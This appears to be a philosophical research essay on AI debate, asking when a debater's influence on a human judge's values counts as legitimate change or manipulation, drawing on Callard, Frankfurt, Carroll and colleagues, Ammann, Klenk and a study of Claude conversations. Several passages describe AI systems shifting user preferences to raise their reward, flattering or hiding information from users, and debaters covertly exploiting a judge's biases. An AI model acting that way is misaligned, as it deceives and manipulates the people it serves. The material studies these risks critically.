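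A judge who has never lived on a street without cars faces a mild version of this problem. The debater arguing for closure may quote residents of another city who fought a closure and would now fight to keep it. Like Paul's vampires, these residents recommend something that has changed them. The city could close the road for six months to let the judge find out for herself, but the trial might also change the values she uses to assess it. This is a far smaller leap than parenthood because she can probably imagine most of what a quiet street is like, though an argument may not be able to convey the rest.

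According to *Aspiration*, The Philosophers' Magazine's review of Callard's book, philosophers who write about such choices tend to assume that a person decides once to be changed and the change then happens by itself. Callard instead describes people who work at acquiring a value, which she calls aspiration. Someone might study classical music because she senses there is something in it she can't yet hear. She partly understands her reason now, but will fully understand it only if she becomes the person she is trying to be. Callard compares her to sailors who must rebuild their boat at sea and can never step off it, but could still turn a rowboat into a warship.

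Callard answers Strawson's dilemma by arguing that the student's standard comes from the value she is trying to learn, not from the values she began with. Callard's *Proleptic Reasons* concludes that the reasons for learning to value something new are not internal, meaning that such learning is not a way of satisfying the values one already has.

This conclusion is open to doubt. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, another review of Callard's book, objects that her aspirants respect their pursuits intellectually but have no desire to engage in them. A real music student probably enjoys some of what she hears and is curious about the rest. Since Williams counts projects and loyalties among the things deliberation can start from, he could perhaps accept the student's reasons as internal. Callard's account is more convincing when people have to work against what they currently value, as when someone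 who prizes their independence becomes a devoted parent.

Aspiration also requires more time than a debate allows and a different kind of helper. Callard says that parents, teachers and lovers can help a person acquire a value but can't do the work for her, and that aspirants rely on people who already love the thing they are struggling to love. A debater has a few short turns, and it earns the same reward whether or not the judge learns to appreciate life on a street without cars. It might persuade her to spend a summer finding out what that life is like. But if she leaves after an hour with a strong new value that nothing she cared about before could have led her to, pressure is a more likely explanation than aspiration.

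### Where the line can be drawn

Researchers can find out whether the debate changed the judge's values by asking her again two weeks later, with all three values in view. They can also often tell whether the debater gave her anything to think about. She can describe the principle about danger or the widower at the bakery, and reconsider either one if the opponent shows that it was misleading. The claim that everyone who loves the city agrees gives her much less to describe or reconsider.

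Nearly every effective argument starts from something the judge already cares about, so checking for that doesn't reliably separate appealing to her values from changing them. Asking whether the new value was really hers all along doesn't work either. After hearing about the bakery, she could say that she has gained a value, or that she always cared about company and had failed to notice it in the shops, and she would vote the same way in both cases.

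A lasting change also makes exploitation harder to identify, because the test is what the judge would decide on reflection, and she would now reflect with different values. Suppose all her beliefs about the road are correct, and the debate has changed her weights to 0.65, 0.2 and 0.15. With her old weights, her leaning is −0.8 and she would reject closure, but with her new ones it is +0.65 and she would accept it. Which weights to use depends on whether she would endorse the change if she knew how it happened, and not on more facts about the road.

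## Which changes the judge would endorse on reflection

One way to decide whether the judge's old or new weight on safety should count is to ask whether she would endorse the change on reflection. She would if she approved of it after learning how it came about and thinking it over. Nobody else then has to decide how much safety is worth. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, describes the same appeal in theories that define a person's good as what she would want if she were fully informed. Although the conditions may be far-fetched, the motivations that count are still the person's own.

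It is hard to tell which changes the judge would endorse on reflection, because the debate may have changed her and because philosophers disagree about what her endorsement would have to involve.

### What counts as approval

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls described people adjusting their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together, a state he called reflective equilibrium. The judge moves towards it when she notices that her support for a smoking ban conflicts with her view of drivers, and revises one of them. Her new weight on safety would pass this test if it fitted her other beliefs after she had considered rival views and the arguments for them, and had finished revising. An opponent in a debate can supply some of those arguments. But fit alone is a weak test, because a judge can also make her views consistent by dropping the better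 ones.

Richard Brandt put more emphasis on facts. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", which meant repeatedly and vividly calling to mind all the relevant information. He ruled out the use of rewards, punishments, loaded language or the prestige of whoever supplies the facts. A judge who despises drivers because she thinks they all come from the suburbs may stop despising them after repeatedly picturing her neighbours behind the wheel. But contempt that somebody taught her as a child might survive any number of facts, even though she might want to be rid of it.

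Harry Frankfurt thought that wishes of this kind matter most. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), he compared two drug addicts, one who hates his craving and one who is happy to act on it. By Frankfurt's standard, the judge endorses her contempt if she wants it to guide her decisions. David Lewis combined this idea with Brandt's in "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989). He argued that something is a value for us if we would want to want it after imagining it as fully as we could. To apply this test, the judge might picture life on the quiet street and the baker's life after her customers have gone, then ask whether she wants to care this much about safety.

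In later work Frankfurt held that it makes no difference to people's freedom how they came to side with a desire. On that view, a debater could give the judge both the contempt and her contentment with it without making her less free. John Christman tried to rule this out in "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), which holds that a desire is a person's own only if she did not resist its development, or would not have resisted if she had been paying attention. She must also be minimally rational, not be deceiving herself, and be free of anything that stops her from reflecting. A judge who has heard only about rude drivers would probably have objected if she had noticed at the time that the examples were selected. Christman's requirement comes closest to reflective endorsement as defined here, because it covers how the change happened as well as the result.

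### Asking before and asking after

A debater that could thoroughly indoctrinate the judge could make her despise drivers, admire others who despise them, and see her former concern for their freedom as a weakness she was lucky to lose. If somebody then explained how the debater had changed her, she would be grateful to the debater and fully approve of what it did.

We could instead ask the judge before a change whether she endorses it, but she would then reject some of the best changes people make. A judge who cares less about injuries to immigrants than about injuries to other people may think it sentimental to care equally. She may also resent anyone who tries to change her view, because she sees moral learning as corruption.

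The table gives a case from the road debate for each combination of answers.

| | She would approve afterwards | She would not approve afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **She would have approved beforehand** | A judge who wants consistent principles changes her view of drivers because it conflicts with her support for the smoking ban, and is glad she did. | A judge who wishes she cared more about safety comes to care so much that she won't let her children walk to school, and misses her old sense of proportion. |
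| **She would not have approved beforehand** | A judge who discounted injuries to immigrants hears from the residents and is ashamed of her old view. Another judge, whom a debater has mocked into despising drivers, is just as pleased with her new one. | A judge who wants to be fair to drivers is dismayed to learn that her new indifference came from hearing only about the rude ones. |

The bottom-left cell is the difficult one because it contains both the moral learning and the indoctrination. The two judges give the same answers before and after, so we can't tell from their approval alone which of them a debater has wronged. Approval at both times doesn't guarantee that a change is acceptable either. A judge might want to become more prejudiced and be pleased when she does, or she might approve both times without learning that the traffic would move to the street beside a school.

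### Writing the standpoint into an objective

Carroll and colleagues formalise the same difficulty by asking what an AI system should maximise if it can influence the people it serves. In their model, each step begins with the world in state s and the person in cognitive state θ, which covers everything that affects her evaluations, including her beliefs and emotions. The system takes an action a, after which both may change. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the rating a person in state θ would give that step, where s′ is the next state of the world, so the same person may rate the same step differently at different times. They call a problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach.

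Bob's case is ambiguous in this sense. If the system shows him conspiracy material three times in a row, the total is −300 by his initial preferences, +300 by his final preferences, and +100 if he rates each step as it happens. Converting him is therefore worse than leaving him alone by his initial preferences, but better by the other two measures.

AI debate is scored by the judge's final preferences, because she gives her verdict after the last speech. Carroll and colleagues put the usual way of training language models on human feedback in the same category, since people compare the responses after reading them. They suggest this may help explain why models flatter people or hide information from them. They describe optimizing for final preferences as "carte blanche" for influence, because the person's earlier objections don't count.

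They compare eight objectives in all, and each of them either allows influence the person may not want or forbids too much.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Favours turning people into someone easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores everything the person wanted earlier |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks in early preferences, and can still change the person |
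| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Cannot help people improve on that path, and can still push them off it |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, if preferences develop as they would have without the system | Often leaves the system nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the present step only | Still permits quick influence such as clickbait, and weakens the system |
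| Privileged reward | One set of preferences the designers consider correct | Designers must know which set is correct |
| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences the person could reach | Often leaves the system nothing to do |

A system that uses only a person's initial preferences can still change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet even though it wouldn't make him happy. If his AI assistant pushes him to become one, he comes to dislike the life and rates it at −10 at every step. By his initial preferences, the assistant should keep pushing. Derek ends up regretting what he had approved beforehand, like the judge who can no longer let her children walk to school.

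Designers also can't solve the problem by changing how far ahead the system plans. A system that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait because it ignores the user's later disappointment. Planning further ahead corrects this, but it also gives the system time to benefit from changing the preferences of someone like Bob. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simplified problems in which a person can switch once, irreversibly, from one set of preferences to another. If the system can get a higher average long-run rating after the switch than without it, a system that maximises real-time ratings over a long enough period will cause the switch.

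ParetoUD is their own proposal. UD stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy is unambiguously desirable if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could reach. The system picks a qualifying policy that can't be swapped for another qualifying one that is better under some of those sets of preferences without being worse under others. A similar test can work for the road if we treat keeping it open as doing nothing. Once the judge learns that most customers come on foot, her leaning is +0.4 with her old weights and +1.45 with her new ones. Both favor closing the road, so nobody needs to decide which weights are really hers. Without that fact, the two sets of weights lead to opposite verdicts, and the road has to stay open.

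But the requirement covers every state the person could reach, and a more persuasive system can bring about more of them. If a debater can turn the judge into someone who hates pedestrians, the values she would then have can rule out an action, even if she never comes to hold them. The better AI systems become at changing people, the less ParetoUD would seem to let them do.

Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers can describe good or bad influence. If we replace the conspiracy material in Bob's case with something that does him good, we judge the system differently, but the mathematics stays the same. This case again belongs in the bottom-left cell of the table. They acknowledge that their model has no direct way to record what a person thinks about moving from one set of preferences to another. The judge can rate closure using either her old or new weights, but she can't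 record her objection that a debater used mockery to make her abandon the old ones.

### Judging the path from where it ends

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limits on how a system may change people. They treat an interaction as a path τ along which the world, the person's beliefs and her preferences all change, and they let the system pursue her well-being only along paths that meet certain constraints. They write their constraint for reflective endorsement as

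D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε,

where θ_T stands for the person's preferences at the final time T. D measures how dissatisfied she would then be with the path, compared with readily available alternatives, and ε is the amount of dissatisfaction they are willing to tolerate.

The objection is that θ_T may be a product of the influence under review. The indoctrinated judge looks back on the path with complete satisfaction, so D is zero and the debater passes. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the result depends on when the evaluation happens, and they mention assessing the path over a longer window as an alternative. Waiting would expose contempt only if it faded, for example after a month.

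Kanwal and Tran have two other constraints that could rule out some of what this one allows. One requires that the system not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. A debater that invents collision figures would violate it, but a debater that only mocks drivers could comply, because the constraint covers only factual error.

The other constraint limits how far and how fast the system may move someone's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. The judge's three weights changed by 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05. Adding these up, which is one of the measures they suggest, gives a distance of 0.3, whether she got there through mockery or through an honest look at her own principles. Their formula also adds up the distance at every step, so a lasting change keeps counting toward the limit while a brief one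 soon stops. The constraint therefore restricts permanent changes most, including moral learning as well as indoctrination. A limit on distance may still be a sensible precaution when nobody knows which of the two is happening.

### Who directs the change

Nora Ammann looks at how a person's values change, which avoids choosing between the earlier self and the later one. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, she argues from three premises: people's values are malleable, some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and AI systems are increasingly able to affect how they change. Developers therefore risk both causing illegitimate changes and blocking legitimate ones, which she calls the value change problem.

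She treats self-determination as the mark of a legitimate change. In one of her examples, a man dozes off at a jazz concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to more concerts until he loves the music. A woman called Elsa comes to love jazz just as much, but only because she joined a jazz-worshipping cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. The man chose the process and could have stopped or redirected it at any time, whereas the cult took most of that control away from Elsa. We can object to what happened to her without deciding whether jazz is worth loving or asking her, now that she is a devoted fan, what she thinks of the change.

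Self-determination comes in degrees. In Ammann's harder example, Finley becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommendation system keeps suggesting videos about it. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley didn't set out to change either, and the system chose the videos largely for commercial reasons. A debate judge is in a similar position. The debater picks what she hears in order to win, although she agreed to listen and the debater's opponent gives her some chance to change course.

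Ammann argues that a society that blocked legitimate change by stopping people from exploring new values would take away an important freedom, even though people can live decently without ever learning to love jazz. Drawing on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, she also describes how this can happen by accident. When people express what they value as a number or a short list, they tend to stop noticing whatever it leaves out. For example, schools that concentrate on grade averages may neglect curiosity. If a city gave its judge a form with boxes for safety, livelihoods and freedom, she might be less likely to notice the widower who depends on the baker for company.

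One of Ammann's readers showed that self-determination has its own version of the standpoint problem. Suppose a pill makes you 1% more like a mass murderer and earns you a million dollars. Taking one makes you more willing to take the next, so you sign a legal agreement that restricts what your future self may do. Your future self may then reject the restrictions, even though you set up the conflict knowingly and freely. Similarly, before the debate, a judge might ask the city to ignore her vote if she comes to care less about shopkeepers. The principle of self-determination doesn't settle whether the city should do so, because her earlier self determines the outcome if the city ignores the vote and her later self does if the city counts it.

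Another reader argued that a change can be acceptable even if the person can't turn back partway, just as it can be sensible to cross a hanging bridge on which it would be dangerous to stop. The person's present self and an ideally informed version of her might both approve of such a change. Ammann thought this argument had merit, but she was wary of relying on the informed version, because there may be more than one and nobody knows what they would accept. She is willing to forgo some good changes to keep her standard.

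### When ideal judges disagree

Her doubt that there is a single ideal self affects every test that depends on what the judge would think after reflection. Equally careful reflection could lead the judge to different conclusions depending on the order in which the judge considered things.

Suppose the judge has unlimited time and hears, among much else, from the cyclist's mother and from a baker who would lose her shop. The mother's account makes her give more weight to safety, and the baker's makes her give more weight to livelihoods. The account she hears first doubles the weight of its value, while the second raises the weight of its value by only a fifth, because she has already changed by then. If she hears the mother first, her weights for safety, livelihoods and freedom end up in the proportions 1.0, 0.36 and 0.2, and her leaning is +0.54. If she hears the baker first, the proportions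 are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, and her leaning is −1.57. In both cases she has heard everything, and she may be content with how she reached her view.

Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that it is unworkable to define a person's well-being by the preferences she would have if fully informed. Murphy (1999) quotes his objection that the limitations these accounts remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Someone who knows about every way of life can't also know, from the inside, what it is like to live one of them without having heard of the others. Rosati (1995) raises a related puzzle in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. People who must choose between, say, a religious life and a secular one would have to compare the loves and hates of the different people they would become.

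These objections weaken the idea that reflection always yields one correct answer more than they weaken the claim that it can rule some answers out. If both versions of the judge learn that most customers come on foot, their leanings become +1.46 and +0.14, so the order no longer affects the verdict. Similarly, if the judge would disown her contempt for drivers in whatever order she considered the facts, she would not endorse it on reflection, even though her ideal selves would disagree about how much safety is worth. They might agree on more if they reflected for longer, but nothing guarantees it.

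It also helps to keep the ideal judge close to the real one. A version of the judge who knew every fact might care about things the real judge would find incomprehensible, and it is hard to see why the real judge should defer to her. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that what my fully informed self could reasonably want me to want depends on what that self could reliably convey to me. A comparable limit for debate would be to count only the information and arguments that someone could actually explain to the judge.

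Murphy goes further and recommends that theories of well-being stop appealing to idealised information at all. Whatever its merits for well-being, this would be a poor way to assess a debate, because the only standard left would be what the judge wants at the time, which a successful debater has just had an hour to influence.

### Telling her and asking again

Researchers can run a modest version of the test by telling the judge how the debater changed her mind. They would show her what it left out and how it argued to judges with other values, and explain that it was rewarded only for winning her vote. She would then reconsider her weights and decide about a different road. If her weight on safety falls back towards 0.5, she probably didn't endorse the change.

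If she keeps the new weight, the evidence is weaker, because the debater may have taught her to distrust explanations like this one. The disclosure could also mislead in the other direction, because people may abandon any change once someone tells them a persuader caused it. To check for this, researchers could give an equally detailed disclosure to a judge who changed her view of drivers after a fair argument about the smoking ban. If that judge also abandons her new view, the disclosure is making people suspicious in general.

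A thoroughly indoctrinated judge would pass this test, so researchers also need the opinion of people the debater hasn't reached. They could recruit people whose weights match the judge's original ones, describe the debater's methods without revealing which side it argued or what she came to believe, and ask whether they would accept being influenced that way. The judge herself could answer the same question before the debate. People can approve of a method without approving in advance of where it leads. Someone who would hate to care more about immigrants may still agree that hearing from a district's residents is a fair way to learn about it, but is unlikely to agree to an hour of mockery. Asking about methods can therefore distinguish the two judges in the bottom-left cell, which asking about results could not.

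We can also test whether the same method can promote the opposite value. If mocking cyclists turns similar judges against cyclists as easily as mocking drivers turned this judge against drivers, her approval of the result is weak evidence about the merits of either view. This is only a warning sign, since most people would also have become attached to a different home town if they had grown up there, and few think anyone wronged them.

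The answers will sometimes conflict. If people with the judge's old values accept the method, and she still stands by the result after the disclosure, there is a good case for counting safety at 0.65. If they reject the method but she is delighted with the result, her delight should count for little, because the method may have produced it too.

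## When influence on values is manipulation

Many people would call an hour of mockery manipulative, but explaining why is harder. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion and from coercion, but they have not agreed on a definition. The choice of definition matters for debate because researchers can't discourage manipulation in training unless they can recognise it, and different speeches count as manipulative under the main definitions.

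### Going around the judge's reason

One common idea is that manipulation bypasses reason, meaning that it influences a person's judgment without depending on their assessment of reasons. The encyclopedia's example is a subliminal message that makes people drink Coke without engaging their deliberation, though real subliminal advertising probably has little power to do this. Something close to this has already happened in AI debate, when the critic won over Google DeepMind's AI judge by writing long answers.

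The philosopher Alfred Mele used the idea of bypassing to explain when a person's values are not really her own. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), he imagined two colleagues, Ann and Beth. Ann works extremely hard because she has come to value philosophy above almost everything else. Beth is just as talented but cares more about other things, until her dean secretly has brainwashers give her Ann's values. Both women now want the same life and are equally happy with wanting it. Mele argued that Beth still doesn't live by these values autonomously, because the brainwashers bypassed her capacities to assess and revise what she cares about, and she can't now get rid of the values they gave her.

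This helps with a judge whom a debater has indoctrinated into despising drivers, since her contentment with her new values no longer counts in the debater's favour. But Mele's brainwashers take over completely, which no debater can do with a few short speeches. The judge can examine the mockery as it happens, and could give up her contempt later if she tried. If manipulation requires that her capacities play no part, the mockery doesn't qualify. Neither do guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure, because people usually notice them and think about how to respond.

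The definition would cover too much if we loosened it to count any non-rational influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of dressing up for a job interview, which can sway an interviewer even though one good outfit is hardly evidence of what someone is like at work. A debater that writes lively sentences also influences the judge by something other than reasons. Appeals to emotion are harder to classify, since sympathy or fear can be a sensible response to the facts.

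### Too little reflection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a definition of manipulation that allows for degrees. Klenk (2021) reports in *(Online) manipulation* that, under this definition, an influence is manipulative to the extent that it fails to "sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation.

Suppose closing the road would slow down one journey in ten. The debater for closure tells the judge that nine journeys in ten would be no slower. She finds this reassuring and votes without considering how many journeys would be slower. Similarly, some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of people survive it than if they hear that 10% die.

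Having to phrase the figure somehow doesn't excuse the debater's choice of phrasing. In the encyclopedia's example against this kind of excuse, passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door.

Sunstein's definition does less well with harmless influences that nobody needs to reflect on. For example, someone who shouts "hold the door!" wants a quick response and isn't manipulating anyone. Klenk also objects that the definition relies on an unstated theory of how people ought to influence one another. For a debate, that theory would have to specify how long the judge needs to think about the detour and how much the debater should help her do it.

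### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting a vulnerability in how they decide. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting them.

A debater trained on thousands of the judge's verdicts might learn that she tends to favour whichever side first mentions the street where she grew up. If it then mentions that street in every opening statement, rereading the transcript won't show her why one side seemed more convincing. Only a comparison of many debates would reveal the effect.

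Some manipulation is open, however. Klenk borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. A woman called Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father thinks the city is dangerous, so he keeps telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear. She feels so guilty that she cancels, though she may know what he is doing. The debater for closure could manipulate the judge just as openly by telling her in every turn that the next death will be her fault if the road isn't closed.

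Susser and colleagues suspect that in most such cases the manipulator tried to hide the strategy and failed. They argue that once people know about an influence, they can take it into account like any other. Klenk replies with the case of a woman who works in online marketing and sees more and more adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She understands how the targeting works and does her best to ignore it, but still begins to doubt her plan not to have children. If this case is realistic, an opponent who points out a guilt trip may not stop it from working. Only experiments could show how often that happens.

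Klenk also makes the more practical objection that if we think manipulation has to be hidden, we might try to solve it by teaching victims to notice it, and leave the manipulators alone. Developers who did this would train judges to spot tricks while the debaters learned new ones from the judges' verdicts.

### Causing mistakes

Robert Noggle argued in a 1996 paper that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals, and that manipulating someone means trying to make them fall short of those ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention falls short if too much of it goes to something less relevant to the choice. This definition fits a debater that talks about the cyclist's death until the judge hardly thinks about the shops, even if everything it tells her is true and she can see what it is doing.

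Pressure is more difficult to explain on this view. A debater might nag the judge until she votes to close the road just to stop the nagging, though she still believes the road should stay open. She has no false belief, and her irritation is justified. Noggle's more recent version (2025) covers this case by treating a choice against one's own better judgment as another kind of mistake.

But giving in to pressure isn't always a mistake. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a terrible cook who tells his wife he will hurt himself unless she eats his food. Eating it may well be the most sensible thing she can do, but he has still manipulated her.

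Noggle's original definition is also hard to apply to a trained debater. It relies on the ideals the manipulator has in mind for the other person, and it may be impossible to tell whether a language model has any view about how much attention a cyclist's death deserves. Other philosophers, including Jason Hanna, use objective standards instead. That seems more practical for debate, since researchers could show that a speech left judges with false beliefs without knowing what the model intended. They would have more trouble showing that a speech misdirected judges' attention, because the debaters disagree partly about how much attention safety deserves.

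### A debater that cares only about the verdict

Klenk's own definition concerns why manipulators choose their methods. In his 2021 paper, someone acts manipulatively if they aim to make another person do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregard whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for it. He called this careless influence, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) he prefers "indifference" because manipulators often plan carefully. He also explains that the influence needn't be intentional. YouTube's "watch next" algorithm, for example, functions to keep people watching, and the aim of showing them reasons to watch a video doesn't affect which one it offers.

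This fits the mockery, the nagging, the guilt trip and the mention of the judge's old street, since the debater uses each only because it works. But a debater rewarded only for verdicts chooses every argument because it works. Suppose it tells the judge that most of the shops' customers come on foot. The claim is accurate and relevant, and she changes her mind because of it. If mocking drivers had won more often in training, though, the debater would have mocked drivers instead.

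Klenk accepts the equivalent conclusion about people. In one of his examples, a politician gives voters good arguments for protecting the environment, although she doesn't care about it and only wants to win. He considers her a manipulator. By the same reasoning, a trained debater manipulates the judge in every debate, even when it tells her exactly what she needs to know.

Klenk even imagines a case where the only way to influence Mr Spock, the logical character from *Star Trek*, is to send him written proofs. He thinks Spock could still be manipulated, even though a proof always gives him a reason. This is hard to accept if we call something manipulation in order to warn people about it. Spock can check each proof, and the sender's indifference doesn't make any of them invalid. It might affect which proofs he receives, but then the problem is that the selection is misleading.

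Klenk thinks manipulation is wrong when it violates the norms that call for persuasion in a particular setting, but that it can be acceptable, as it often is when parents manipulate young children. Whether a debater's indifference is a problem therefore depends on what the norms of debate should be. Klenk also acknowledges that his view could classify too many generative AI systems as manipulative.

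### The advocate's reply

A barrister may produce a train ticket to prove her client's alibi only because it will get him acquitted, and without the ticket she might have tried to make the jury cry. But the ticket is a good reason to acquit him, the jurors can see that it is, and the prosecution has had the chance to challenge it as a forgery. Nobody would order a retrial on learning that she cared only about winning. If the trial is fair, it is fair because of the rules the advocates compete under, and the same could be true of a debate between two AI systems.

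This reply can use Klenk's own terms. If arguments that give the judge no good reasons tend to lose, training will remove them. The debater will then use the figure about customers because it reveals a reason, even though the debater earns reward only for winning. This explanation relies on the training procedure rather than the debater's motives.

Training will do this only if the right arguments win. Suppose a debater can spend its last turn on the customer figures, which win 60% of debates, or on mocking drivers, which wins 70%. Training will then favour mockery. If a referee catches a share c of the mocking speeches and counts each as a loss, mockery wins 0.7(1 − c) of the time, which is less than 0.6 once c is above one-seventh. The referee could therefore miss most of the mockery and the customer figures would still win more often. But training would also favour whatever kind of mockery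 the referee is worst at recognising, so c might not stay that high.

The procedure must first guarantee that sound arguments win more often than the tactics used in place of them. The judge also has to know that both debaters are arguing to win, or she may mistake their choice of topic for honest advice. Each debater needs the knowledge and the opportunity to answer whatever the other tells the judge, including anything said in the final turn. Somebody else must speak for the people neither debater represents, such as the residents of the street that would get the extra traffic.

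Rules can treat both debaters equally and still allow manipulation. If both debaters may use mockery, the judge will hear drivers and cyclists ridiculed for equal amounts of time without learning anything about the road.

Courts also have protections that AI debate lacks. Barristers have a duty not to mislead the court and can lose their careers if they breach it. Jurors usually hear a single case, so an advocate gains little by reshaping their values. A debate judge may hear hundreds of cases, and her verdicts train the debaters she will hear next. The advocate's reply is therefore more convincing about a single verdict than about lasting changes to the judge's values, which trials are not designed to detect.

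### Manipulation with and without value change

*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes preference change in general from permissible preference change and from manipulation. In the road debate, manipulating the judge and changing her values can each happen without the other.

| | Her values stay the same | Her values change lastingly |
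|---|---|---|
| **Manipulation** | The debater tells her in every turn that the next death will be her fault. She votes to close the road to escape the guilt, but cares about safety no more than before. | The debater mocks drivers until she despises them, and she still does six months later. |
| **No manipulation** | The debater shows her that most customers come on foot, and its opponent has a fair chance to dispute the figure. | People who live beside the school describe what the extra traffic would be like, and she comes to care more about residents of streets like theirs. |

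The bottom-left cell depends on the advocate's reply succeeding. Under Klenk's definition, a debater belongs in the top row if its only reason for showing the judge the customer figures is to win.

Manipulation can also prevent a change in values. Suppose the judge has begun to doubt her feeling that injuries to immigrants matter less than injuries to other people. A debater whose case depends on that feeling praises her common sense until the doubt passes. Researchers who looked only for changed values would miss this manipulation.

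A case can move between cells after the debate. Franklin and colleagues note that behaviour often comes before the preference that seems to explain it. A judge who voted for closure out of guilt may later conclude from her vote that she must care a great deal about safety. The manipulation will then have changed her values, although the debater only needed her vote.

### Value judgments in real conversations

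*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for related problems in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. It separated distorted beliefs from value judgments and actions that don't reflect a person's own values. In its example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince them that the forest is only scrubland, or it could leave the facts alone and pressure them, without their realising, into ranking economic needs above the environment.

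A transcript seldom shows what a person really values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for distortion. For value judgments, they measured how far the user had handed moral decisions over to the assistant. At the lowest of four levels, the assistant helps people clarify their own values and offers several perspectives. At the highest, users systematically rely on it to tell them what is right. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest. In a validation test, more than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's, a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

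Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations had severe potential for distorted value judgments. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was more common, at 0.076%. The researchers also studied 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgments, in which the assistant most often judged someone's character, for instance by calling a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". Users nearly always asked for these judgments and rarely disputed them.

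The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but no distorted value judgments. Sharma and colleagues caution against reading much into this, because their method could detect harm only if users recognised it and mentioned it in the same conversation. If an assistant had thoroughly changed a user's values, the user would have no regret to express.

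They also found, in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, that those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of positive ratings than average. The share was well below average when there were signs of actual harm to a user's value judgments or actions, often the user's own expressions of regret. This bears on the use of verdicts as a training signal, because the judge in a debate gives her verdict before she has had much chance to regret anything.

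Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts the responses people will prefer and can replace their judgments in training. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 responses to prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. This barely changed the rate of such answers. A model that predicts a debate judge's verdicts might also do little to discourage manipulation, unless its developers train it specifically to do so.

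The study can't show how often debaters would manipulate judges, because the people in it were talking to a single assistant with no opponent to argue the other side, and many of them wanted to be told what to think. But its lowest level raises a question about how to assess debaters. A debater can't offer the judge several perspectives without arguing against itself, so it would score badly however fairly it argued. Only the debate as a whole could meet that standard, which somewhat supports the advocate's view that fairness is a property of the procedure.

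### Manipulation in European law

Franklin and colleagues quote Article 5 of the 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act, which would have banned systems that use subliminal techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause physical or psychological harm. The final Act also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It bans these techniques if their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to make decisions they otherwise would not have made, and must cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 distinguish such techniques from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy.

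Because the ban covers effects as well as intentions, a regulator might not have to prove that anyone intended a debater to distort the judge's decision. This suits systems that learn their methods in training. But most debates about roads would probably be excluded because the ban requires significant harm, unless a shopkeeper's lost business counts. The ban also applies to behaviour, so it would not cover a debater that made the judge care less about drivers until that change affected a decision in a way likely to cause such harm.

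## Emotional appeals as reasons and as ways around reason

The debater arguing to close the riverside road could quote a statement from the dead cyclist's mother. The statement would probably move the judge more than the collision figures, and the opponent might call it manipulative for that reason. Whether the opponent is right depends partly on what emotions are. The statement gives the judge a reason to close the road if pity helps her recognize something true about it, but it bypasses her reasoning if pity only stops her from thinking about anything else.

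### Two views of emotion

Aristotle's *Rhetoric* treats emotional appeals both as ways around reason and as reasons. Early on, he complains about speakers who stir up a jury's anger, envy or pity, and compares this to bending a ruler before using it. Later he defines pity as pain at a serious and undeserved harm to someone, of a kind that could also happen to us or someone close to us. A speaker who wants a jury's pity must therefore convince them that the harm was serious and undeserved, and an opponent can dispute both points.

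Theories of this kind treat emotions as appraisals of something as good or bad for what we care about. In *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), Martha Nussbaum argues that we feel compassion when we judge that someone has suffered badly, that they didn't deserve it, and that they matter to us. Testimony might change a judge's values by affecting the last of these judgments, since the mother's account could make a stranger's son matter to the judge.

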